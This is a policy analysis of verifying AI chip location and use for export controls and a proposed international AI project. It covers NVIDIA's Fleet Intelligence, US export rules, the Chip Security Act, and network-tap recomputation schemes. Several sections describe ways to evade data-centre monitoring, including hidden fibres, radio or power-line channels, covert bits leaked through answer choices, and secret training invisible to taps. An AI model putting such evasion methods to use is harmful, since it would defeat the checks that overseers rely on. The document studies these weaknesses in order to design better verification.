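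Location verification has two large gaps. First, it can't show why a chip has stopped responding. The chip may be broken, switched off, disconnected for security reasons or being shipped to someone else, so the members would need a rule about how long a chip may go without responding before inspectors visit. Second, it can't show who is using a chip or for what. A chip in an approved building in Malaysia responds the same way whether a local hospital or a foreign army has rented it, and whether it is analyzing X-rays or training a forbidden model. The US government tried to deal with remote users separately, through an export rule in November 2026.

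### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

The largest practical trial of such checks comes from NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced monitoring software that data-centre operators could choose to install. It said the software would help prevent overheating and find faulty parts. It also said its chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The software, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026).

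The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads measurements such as power use, temperature, errors and how busy each chip is, and sends them to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. It can't change the machine's settings, and its source code is public, so the operator can see what it collects.

A separate function, called attestation, checks the chip's identity and software. The agent requests measurements of the chip's low-level software, and the chip signs them using certificates that trace back to NVIDIA. An NVIDIA server then compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA says this happens daily or on demand. Attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, although the service can monitor Hopper chips in other ways. Attestation is much harder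 to forge than the ordinary readings, which pass through a computer that the operator controls.

How the service establishes location is less clear. According to version 1.1 of NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the operator sorts its machines into "compute zones", which may be data centres, states or countries. A new machine appears as "unassigned" until somebody assigns it to one. The guide describes no check on whether the assignment is true, so a zone shows only where the operator says the machine is. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software could also estimate location from the time signals take to travel between the customer's systems and NVIDIA's servers, with about the precision of ordinary internet geolocation. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted that NVIDIA had not formally confirmed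 this.

The software was voluntary at first, but NVIDIA has since made it harder to refuse. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November, NVIDIA said it would require all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. The requirement is meant to let neoclouds "verify the identity and location of their products" in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, according to the press release quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

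NVIDIA said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is a large trial, but it covers only about a third as many chips as the hypothetical 100-day training run above, and NVIDIA says that its own cloud fleet contains hundreds of thousands. The count also doesn't show how many diverted chips the tool has found, and smugglers have no reason to install it. The tool could still help to expose smuggling if NVIDIA compared enrolled chips with its sales records and asked about the chips that weren't enrolled.

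TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that NVIDIA gave neither a start date for its Fleet Intelligence requirement nor the method of checking location during audits. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership* adds that the company did not disclose how it would enforce the rule or what penalties it would impose. NVIDIA will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery, which suggests that it does not consider the software sufficient by itself.

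Customers may accept the burden if it gets them chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at a US server company with a Malaysian hub, who worried that new US rules would slow business with honest customers but said his firm would use the tool if it helped them get approval. A joint project could make a similar offer to applicants, but it would have to change who runs the service. At present, the chip's American manufacturer receives the data, holds the reference values and decides whether a chip has passed. A Chinese applicant might reasonably object to that, and China would have the same reason to doubt a report about American chips.

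### What chip smuggling shows

Before any of this software existed, export licences and buyers' declarations were supposed to keep advanced chips out of China. The smuggling record is therefore a rough test of how well paperwork works without technical checks.

Nobody has a reliable total for the smuggling of restricted chips to China. C4ADS, a US nonprofit, examined transactions between 2022 and 2025 and found $13.4 million in restricted NVIDIA chips moving through regional trade routes. Sellers and buyers used research projects, shell companies and shipments through other Southeast Asian countries. Tom's Hardware reports that US authorities believe billions of dollars' worth of hardware has reached Chinese buyers through third parties. If that means at least $2 billion, the shipments C4ADS traced are less than 1% of the suspected trade.

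C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company. Nobody has shown how much of that hardware, if any, went to China. By November 2026, the US and Singaporean governments had been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year, and the company denied wrongdoing. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that his company had studied Megaspeed's installations and "counted every one" of the chips. Even if the count was right, it would not show who had been using them.

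Belfield wrote in 2025 that most assessments considered chip diversion relatively small. This may be compatible with the official suspicion, since a few billion dollars is a small share of world sales. But a joint project should care more about the absolute number of chips. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $2 billion buys about 67,000. With the round numbers used earlier for power, these chips could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about 14 months if assembled in one place, though they are probably spread among many buyers. A project that relied on licences and declarations alone could still miss enough chips to matter, and after several years of enforcement the governments concerned did not know how many had been diverted.

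### Which privileges could open now

The project could offer members hosted use and rented computing power with today's tools, as long as it runs the data centres. It would still have difficulty verifying who customers are and what they rent elsewhere. Checks on a cloud customer's identity and ownership are rated near-term, mainly because providers do not yet share information, so a customer refused by one can go to another. The project could require members to report large rentals from other providers, and keep allowances small at first while it learns how reliable those reports are.

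Chips on an applicant's soil are a harder case. Declarations, customs records, inspections and timed signals can together give decent evidence of how many chips there are and where, but much weaker evidence of what they compute. NVIDIA also says its chips have no kill switches, which implies that the share *s* of computing power the project could disable remotely is close to zero. With the same invented values as before, the expected loss is 0.1 × 20 × 24 = 48 units, compared with a tolerated loss of 5.

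The members could still export a smaller number of chips. If harm is proportional to the number of chips, exporting about a tenth as many would reduce the loss to 5. The limit may be higher, because a cluster too small for frontier training may do much less than a tenth of the harm, or lower if a state can combine the cluster with smuggled chips. In either case, today's tools are good enough to support a modest quota with regular inspections, and the quota could grow as the applicant's record lengthened.

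Today's tools offer little help with research results and almost none with model weights, so an applicant for weights would still have to wait. But for hosted use, rented computing power and a small quota of chips, the project could set conditions on conduct, requiring an applicant to declare its chips, admit inspectors, install the agent and respond to the landmarks. An applicant can start meeting all of these conditions on its own.

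## Have governments already linked chip access to security checks?

The United States already decides how many advanced AI chips many foreign buyers may have, and since 2025 it has considered several ways of offering them more in return for better security. Its export law is the nearest working example of tiered access. Unlike in a joint project, one state sets the terms and the recipients have no vote. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a major US chip rule was due to take effect on 19 November 2026, two months before the comment deadline of 19 January 2027, so foreign companies had to start complying before the government finished hearing their objections. Buyers also get only hardware or rented computing power, with no share in any research or model.

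### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration came closest to a tiered system with its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while making the best US models and large clusters of chips available to buyers and countries that accepted certain security measures.

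The rule divided countries into three groups, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The United States and 18 close allies faced few restrictions, while countries in the lowest group could import no advanced chips. Buyers in the middle group could get more chips by accepting more conditions. The last column of the table shows how long a 10²⁷ FLOP training run would take with each allowance if one operator controlled all the chips, again using the round figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip.

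| Position of a buyer in the middle group | Allowance in NVIDIA H100s | Time for a 10²⁷ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| Small order, no licence needed | 1,700 per buyer | 47 years |
| No validated status | 50,000 for the whole country | 19 months |
| No validated status, but the government has a formal agreement with the US | 100,000 for the whole country | 10 months |
| Validated operator that meets strict security requirements | 320,000 | 3 months |

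A small buyer could not get nearly enough chips to train a frontier model, whereas a validated operator could get enough to train one within a few months. Each increase in access depended on actions such as a company improving its security or a government signing an agreement, so neither had to wait for anyone to invent a verification method. The rule also controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights, which a joint project would probably share last.

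None of this was tested, because the government dropped the rule without replacing it around 15 May 2025, the deadline for exporters to comply with most of it. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the government formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, stating in a new rule that the old one "has never been enforced". There is therefore no record of how many operators would have qualified, or of whether Washington would have honoured the larger quotas for those that did.

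### The March 2026 draft

In March 2026, Tom's Hardware described a draft that instead set requirements by the size of the order. Buyers of up to 1,000 GB300s, a newer and much faster NVIDIA chip than the H100, would get quick approval. Buyers of more would need the Commerce Department's permission before applying for a licence, and would have to disclose their business activities and possibly admit US inspectors. An operator seeking 200,000 or more in one country would also have to invest in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have to give Washington national security assurances.

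The draft would have applied these steps to the 18 allies as well. Its investment condition resembled recent licences for the United Arab Emirates, which had to invest a dollar in US infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. This is an odd security measure because a large investment does not show what the buyer does with its chips, though it does give the buyer something to lose, which may discourage cheating.

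The Commerce Department confirmed only that officials were discussing how to formalise the approach it had used in the Middle East, and denied that it was returning to the Diffusion Rule. It does not appear to have issued a final rule with thresholds at 1,000 and 200,000 chips, and the rule it issued eight months later is structured differently.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

While the status of the Diffusion Rule was unresolved, Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips could apparently rent them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips as companies built data centres there to sell computing power to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence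 Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips abroad.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from restricted countries. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. TPP, or total processing performance, multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

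TPP of one H100 ≈ 1,000 × 16 = 16,000

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

The limit covers all restricted-country customers together. A data centre that rented 500 H100s to one Chinese company and 300 to another would provide 12.8 million TPP and need a licence. The limit is also fairly low. The Diffusion Rule's small-order allowance of 1,700 chips comes to about 27 million TPP, more than twice as much. With the round figure used above, 750 chips would take about two years to match the computation used to train GPT-4, and more than a century to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

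A company might try to rent 750 chips from each of several data centres. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule counts separate sites together if a network joins them into a single pool. That should cover a training job spread over several sites, but only if the operators find out about each other. A joint project would have the same difficulty adding up a member's rentals from different providers.

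To apply the limit, exporters must obtain records of the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the government will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains a model for a Chinese company. These checks use company registers, contracts and questionnaires, so a well-made shell company could defeat them, though an honest data centre could start complying at once.

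The duty continues after delivery. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs new permission if it later starts providing that much computing power to Chinese customers. Data centres that were already doing so had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, if the exporter reports the arrangement. This exemption depends on what the chips compute, but the only evidence of that is the parties' own statements.

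The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any purpose, because the government considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Recipients with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports to the government, which WilmerHale says it must do monthly. According to Holland & Knight, exports to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, except for deals that involve only preapproved companies. A Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor could therefore need a licence when an American-owned one with identical equipment and security does not. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. It is unclear whether such disclosure would help a country get off the list.

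Recipients also have little protection if the US government reinterprets its rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its regulations. It now says that since 2023 it has been illegal to export chips to a data centre if a company from a restricted country remotely uses more than half of the centre's computing power. It has invited companies that broke this rule to report themselves. WilmerHale questions whether the agency has the legal authority for everything in the new rule, since Congress considered but did not pass a bill granting such powers. A state that joined a project by treaty would want a say in how the members interpreted its obligations.

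### How the Chip Security Act stages its duties

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, is closer to a technology condition because its duties depend on which methods are feasible. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025 with four stages:

1. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department must require advanced chips to have location verification before export, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law.
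2. Within one year, it must study further mechanisms, including ways to verify what a chip is computing and to change how a chip works if someone has acquired it illegally.
3. If it finds any of them appropriate, it must require them within two years of finishing the study.
4. From the second year, it must report annually on new mechanisms and make any recommendations for looser export limits on chips that carry the required ones.

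The order follows technical readiness. A joint project with a technology condition would make the applicant wait until a method was ready, whereas the bill would let buyers keep importing chips and would not yet require exporters to use the method. The text is less clear about what would happen if no location technique were feasible on the first day. A strict reading would stop exports, because every chip must have location verification before it leaves, while a more generous one would require nothing, because the government could demand only feasible techniques.

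Later drafts largely avoid this problem by accepting existing methods. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval of the bill on 26 March 2026. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered another revision, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), apparently for the House's annual defence bill.

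| | Introduced text, May 2025 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| What satisfies it | Location verification | Site audits, attestations by approved companies, location signals, or another method that Commerce accepts |
| First study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| If a mechanism is appropriate | Commerce "shall" require it | Commerce "may" require it |
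| First report on looser export limits | Within two years | Within 210 days |
| Waiver | None | Possible if the mechanisms hurt US competitiveness and other conditions hold |

An attestation here is a company's formal statement that all its chips are accounted for, which is weaker evidence than a signed report from the chip. American companies could give such statements about chips they control abroad, but foreign companies could do so only if Commerce judged them reliable. Commerce could also require different mechanisms from different regions and companies, in effect creating tiers.

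The amendment also narrows what a mechanism has to detect. The introduced text required licensed exporters to report credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in the licence, or with a different user. Under the amendment, a mechanism has to detect whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". The amendment's studies no longer have to consider how to verify what a chip computes, although Commerce could still include this under "any other method". Leaving it out would be a serious loss for a joint project, which needs to know what its members' chips compute before it can export large numbers of them. The amendment also contains no instruction to require kill switches, or location methods that need hardware changes.

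The deadlines allow long delays. If Congress passed the amendment's text in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due in December 2027. Commerce could finish its first study of further mechanisms in December 2028 and take until December 2030 to require any of them, if it required any at all. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, criticizes similar deadlines in the March version. Rehman also notes that the bill calls for "periodic" audits instead of surprise ones, so a dishonest operator could prepare for them. Rehman adds that the bill allows Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user but doesn't require it to. Such a record could later help to verify a treaty.

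The act had not become law by early December 2026. The House passed its defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but the Senate's version stalled. Eastland, writing in Business Standard after a Senate hearing on 3 December, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills into the final defence package with minimal changes. Congress had not yet released the package's text or voted on it, so the June amendment is the best public guide to what the act will require. Eastland's description of a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" suggests that audits would still suffice. Enactment is likely because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but in 2025 NVIDIA and the White House got a different chip measure removed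 from that year's bill.

### Is chip tracking "potentially infeasible"?

When lawmakers introduced the act in May 2025, they said the technology for it already existed. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that the reaction of NVIDIA's representatives in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his remarks, summarising an MIT Technology Review interview.

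Foster wants the bill to pass, and he said that NVIDIA never put anything in writing. The company did not respond to requests for comment. But NVIDIA's later conduct supports him. It required foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software for location audits, which it would hardly have done if it thought that tracking was impossible.

The two claims are partly compatible. The association also speaks for other companies, some of which may lack the necessary hardware or software. Making a chip report its location is also easier than making that report hard to forge, and NVIDIA has not published evidence that its software can withstand a determined smuggler. The objection fits the 2025 text better than the version that the House committee approved in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) describes that version as potentially requiring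 "on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers", and companies have long carried out audits.

The dispute shows a risk for any project that makes access depend on whether verification methods are ready. The companies that know most about whether a method works may lose money if governments adopt it, so it matters who certifies that the method is ready. In this case, the public heard that tracking might be infeasible and learned eight months later, secondhand, that the leading chip designer may have disagreed.

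Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. If the government could withhold such licences, it could disable a larger share *s* of exported computing power. For a joint project, that would do more to justify larger exports than location tracking alone.

### Does better verification automatically bring more chips?

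None of these laws makes greater access automatic once a technology is ready. The Chip Security Act comes closest, but it only permits more access. The introduced text includes a statement of Congress's opinion, expressing the hope that security mechanisms will allow "larger shipments" to partner countries. That statement does not bind the Commerce Department, and the June amendment omits it. Both versions include the report that may recommend looser limits. The amendment brings the first report forward to 210 days, which is good for buyers, but Commerce would not have to act on the report.

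Suppose the act passes and, in 2029, engineers perfect a way to check what a chip computes. Commerce might then require exporters to use it, and might recommend letting more chips into Malaysia. But a Malaysian company with the mechanism on all its chips would still need a licence to buy more, and Commerce could refuse. The act could even reduce access in the short term. The Congressional Budget Office expects the committee's version to lead the government to deny more licences.

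Access has also grown without any advance in verification. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would deny licences for certain chips to China and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The conditions included capping shipments at half the number sold to US customers and having the recipient promise to screen remote users. By 11 May, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is more than 17 times the 50,000 chips that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a typical middle-group country without validated operators.

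None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and NVIDIA later stopped selling its licensed H200 chips to China. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the defence package, would block sales of the next generation of chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. Lau and colleagues describe a version with a permanent ban. Neither version makes lifting the ban depend on verification technology.

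A government has some reason to keep this discretion. The cap on shipments to China, for example, protects the supply of chips to American customers, and officials could not use any verification method to determine how many chips to reserve for those customers. But if the government keeps this discretion, a buyer that invests in verification has no assurance of getting anything in return.

An automatic rule would have to name a verification method, set a test for its readiness, and require officials to grant a fixed increase in access, such as from 50,000 to 100,000 chips, once the method passed. The Diffusion Rule had fixed increases but tied them to conduct, while the Chip Security Act provides for regular studies of new methods but attaches no increase to them. A joint project could combine fixed increases with regular studies if its members were willing to give up the power to refuse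 an increase.

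## What could equipment added to existing data centres prove?

Inspectors can already find out roughly how many chips a state has and where they are, but not what the chips compute. Engineers could fill this gap with new chips that report what they compute, or with monitoring devices attached to machines already in data centres. The attached devices would probably be ready sooner. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya points out that new AI hardware takes years to arrive, and aims for equipment that an operator could install within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. An applicant that already owned 50,000 chips could attach this equipment to them, but would have to replace them all if the rules required new chips.

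Add-on devices also avoid the need for one chip that rival states would both trust. A saboteur in a chip factory can alter the chemical treatment of the silicon without changing the layout, and inspectors would struggle to see this even with an electron microscope. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust. According to Cankaya, they failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. In the add-on scheme, each side brings processors it trusts and checks the other side's results. The only parts both sides must trust are those without software, such as the glass that splits a light signal.

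### How the main scheme works

The operator owns the data centre, and the verifier acts for the other members. The main device is a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it.

1. A tap on the cable between the data centre and the outside world copies the traffic. It cuts the copy into slices and computes a hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the slice, and nobody can reconstruct the contents from it.
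2. The tap sends the hashes to the verifier through a glass splitter, which gives the operator an identical copy. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. The operator stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which slices belong to which job.
4. Days or months later, inspectors pick some of the hashes at random.
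5. The operator feeds the matching slices, along with the model and its settings, into a sealed cluster of computers. The cluster computes the hashes again, so the operator can't substitute other data.
6. The cluster repeats the work, compares the result with the recorded one and releases only a verdict.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia declares that it answers customers' questions with an approved model. Six weeks later, inspectors draw a slice that contains one of the answers. If the approved model gives the same answer to the same question, the declaration holds for that slice. If engineers had secretly retrained the model, its answer would probably differ. The machine that reruns the model receives the question but not the recorded answer, because a sabotaged machine could copy that answer instead of running the model.

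An operator that can't produce the data behind a hash fails the check outright. A result that doesn't match is harder to interpret, because the operator may have lied or may have recorded a setting wrongly. Cankaya leaves it to the negotiators to set a procedure for finding out which.

Much of the equipment resembles products already in commercial use. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, expect a demonstration version of the AI device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The full system is at an earlier stage. Cankaya calls the overall design a working draft and published it to attract corrections.

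### Who runs the sealed cluster?

Under the scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a data centre that both sides have verified could run the checks without revealing anyone's secrets. Cankaya prefers at least three small clusters inside the operator's own building, with one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three would receive the same data, and a verdict would be released only if their results matched. The clusters might fit into three server racks, and the operator's confidential data would never leave the site.

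The verifier's machines would still process the operator's model weights and customer data, so even a leak of a few bits could matter. A sabotaged machine could leak one bit by producing a deliberate mismatch. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many faults would trigger an investigation.

Each side also needs engineers who can build devices that it trusts. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people at a workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on a minimum version of the scheme. They also found that China had essentially no research community working on AI treaty verification. If a Chinese applicant refused to rely on Western devices, somebody in China would first have to learn to build alternatives.

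A mathematical alternative, the zero-knowledge proof, would remove the need for a sealed cluster. The operator would prove that a stated computation produced a stated result without showing the data to any of the verifier's machines. In one test that Cankaya cites, one NVIDIA A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (word fragments). At that speed, 300 proofs would take just under three days. But frontier models are far larger, and these proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals.

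### Why honest runs may not match

The rounding can also make repeated runs give different results, because the total depends on the order in which the machine adds the numbers. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds that to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

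AI chips divide long sums among many small processors, and the order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software, how the operator has split the AI model across chips, and how many requests the machine handles at once. A different order can slightly change the result. When two words are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. An honest operator could therefore fail the check. If the check accepts several answers to allow for this, a dishonest operator could send out a hidden message through its choice of answers.

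One remedy is to record the conditions of each run and reproduce the order of the additions exactly. Cankaya says that only the number of requests handled together changes from moment to moment, so the operator would have to log little more than one extra number per step. Cankaya has reproduced runs exactly on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, but the software is not yet efficient. The other remedy is a statistical test called DiFR, which allows small differences and checks whether the claimed model could plausibly have produced the answer. DiFR is easier to run, but it leaves the operator some room to hide information.

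### How many samples are enough?

The inspectors only need to repeat a small part of the work. If a share *f* of the work is undeclared and they check *n* random samples of all of it, the chance that they catch at least one case is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

This is the formula used earlier for missing chips, so 300 samples again give about a 95% chance of detecting a 1% share, however large the data centre is.

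The formula assumes that checking a false declaration always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, *f* is effectively halved. The chance of detection with 300 samples then falls to 78%, and the inspectors need about 600 samples to get back to 95%.

False alarms are a separate problem. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If hardware faults caused one in a million checks of honest work to fail, the members would have a few false alarms every day. They could not treat each one as a treaty violation, but if they dismissed them all, a cheater could blame its failed checks on faulty hardware. The system would need a long trial period so that both sides could learn what its ordinary errors look like.

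### What a tap can miss

The inspectors can sample only the work that the tap records, so the scheme depends on covering every cable and machine. To bypass the tap, an operator might lay an extra fibre, hide a radio transmitter or send signals through the power lines. Cankaya therefore assumes guards or cameras, sensors for radio and sound, and a record of who enters and which devices they touch. The scheme also can't detect a data centre that the state never declared.

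Limiting the speed of hidden channels can make them useless for some purposes. According to Cankaya, keeping them below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, sending out a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years, but a one-megabyte research document would take a little over two hours.

A tap on the outside cable also misses work that sends nothing out. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it prevents the results from being removed but does not directly prevent the secret work. An operator could use a tenth of the chips to train a forbidden model for months without sending any unusual traffic, and the inspectors' 300 samples could all be genuine answers to customers.

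Taps inside the data centre would help, because machines that train a model together constantly exchange numbers. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the edge would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, and optical taps inside it about 0.2–1.5%. The traffic inside is so heavy that the taps would probably have to record only random samples of it. Short links within a rack often use copper, which the verifier can't tap with a simple glass splitter. Tapping these links would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and at least a year of preparation before manufacturing.

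### Power, memory and bandwidth

Power meters can also help find work that stays inside the data centre. Inspectors can estimate how much computing a site did from its electricity use, then subtract the jobs the operator declared. Lucid Computing, a start-up whose pilot is described below, aims to estimate computation from power to within 10%. On the round figures used earlier, 290,000 chips could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in 100 days. If the operator could hide a tenth of the chips' work within the margin of error, the same run would take 1,000 days. Power meters could therefore greatly slow a secret training run, but they could not rule one out.

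Inspectors can also test whether an operator has erased a machine's memory. They fill the memory with incompressible random data, then demand pieces of it at unpredictable moments. If the operator had kept a hidden file, there would be no room for all the random data, and fetching the missing pieces from another machine would take longer. Cankaya gives access times of about 0.1 microseconds for a machine's own memory and 1–2 microseconds for a neighbour's. The working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes to fill, and their disks would take hours. Cankaya knew of no demonstration that a timing device on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Even a perfect test would show only that these machines no longer hold a model, since there might be a copy elsewhere.

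The members could also limit the bandwidth between groups of chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Summary* notes that large training runs need fast connections between clusters. Suppose a run has 10,000 steps and the groups exchange two terabytes after each one. At one gigabit per second, each exchange takes about four and a half hours, and all of them together take about five years. But if the groups exchange results only once every 500 steps, the total falls to less than four days. Exchanging results less often may make training less efficient, but methods for training over slow links are improving. MIRI therefore warns that such indirect limits are hard to make robust against a determined cheater.

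### The pilots at Amodo and Lucid

Two small companies are trying to turn parts of this into working equipment. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a recomputation system with network taps and DiFR on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published after late July 2026. This system is the closest pilot to the main scheme. Amodo is also working on memory erasure, power analysis and tap design.

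Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a different experiment, on two servers with eight H100 chips each. Lucid is installing them in a government-funded research institute that runs real workloads. The first version would check where the servers are, whether their activity matches a list of declared jobs, and which model they have loaded. It would rely mainly on signed reports from the hardware, including from trusted execution environments, and on measurements of power and network use. The first version doesn't include recomputation, which Lucid intends to add later, so its success would provide little evidence that the main scheme works.

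The institute's red team will try to break the system by forging the signed reports, falsifying power readings, routing traffic through hidden channels and tampering with the equipment. Lucid will not see the test plan in advance, and the two organisations agreed to publish the results even if they are negative. A failure could therefore be as useful to a joint project as a success. The programme lasts 18 months, so if it began in mid-2026, it would finish around the end of 2027.

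Neither company's account gives any test results. Lucid reports that Amodo's review of the field rated recomputation server security, tap installation and physical security as "not on track", and that red-teaming of recomputation had not started. Lucid says that its system is not treaty-grade and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. A separate Lucid site in Sunnyvale, California, lets outside researchers test their methods for free, but Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* lists one installed cabinet and does not guarantee any AI chips.

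### How soon could states rely on this?

*Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that rules on data-centre computing could become verifiable in a "few years", which may mean five. Its summary table rates such rules as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. The estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will learn to train large models efficiently across many small data centres, so inspectors will have to cover small sites too. States would still have to build and install the monitoring devices and set up the trusted data centre.

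The five years start only when the serious effort begins. Two pilots covering a rack and two servers hardly amount to a serious effort, and Cankaya describes the field as short of money and skilled people. If governments began a large programme in 2027, a joint project could plan on having the equipment around 2032. It might arrive sooner, but the founders would be unwise to promise applicants an earlier date.

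*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification for rules on work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. Any one layer, if complete, should be able to verify compliance on its own, and the others would cover its weaknesses.

| Layer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | States may not trust the suppliers, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
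| Network taps | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Power meters and similar sensors, with recomputation | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Cheaters may have few and loyal accomplices |
| Interviews with staff | People may lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Third parties find it hard to check the findings |

Add-on equipment covers the second and third layers. The paper describes all six layers as largely independent, but these two share some weak points. Both would probably need a trusted cluster for their analysis, and both depend on guards to keep the operator away from the devices, so an attack on the cluster or a bribed guard could defeat both. According to the paper, states will probably be able to get around both layers until researchers make substantial progress. The last three layers need much less preparation,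 so a project could combine them with early taps and meters while engineers improve the equipment.

### Which privileges could the equipment support?

If the pilots succeed and engineers can scale them up, a state could show that a monitored data centre serves only approved models. With taps or power meters inside the data centre, it could also show that no large training run is happening there. This would help most with chips in an applicant's country, but also with rented computing power, because the project could check a customer's job without reading the customer's data. The same equipment in the project's own data centres would let other members check that the host state was not running secret work there.

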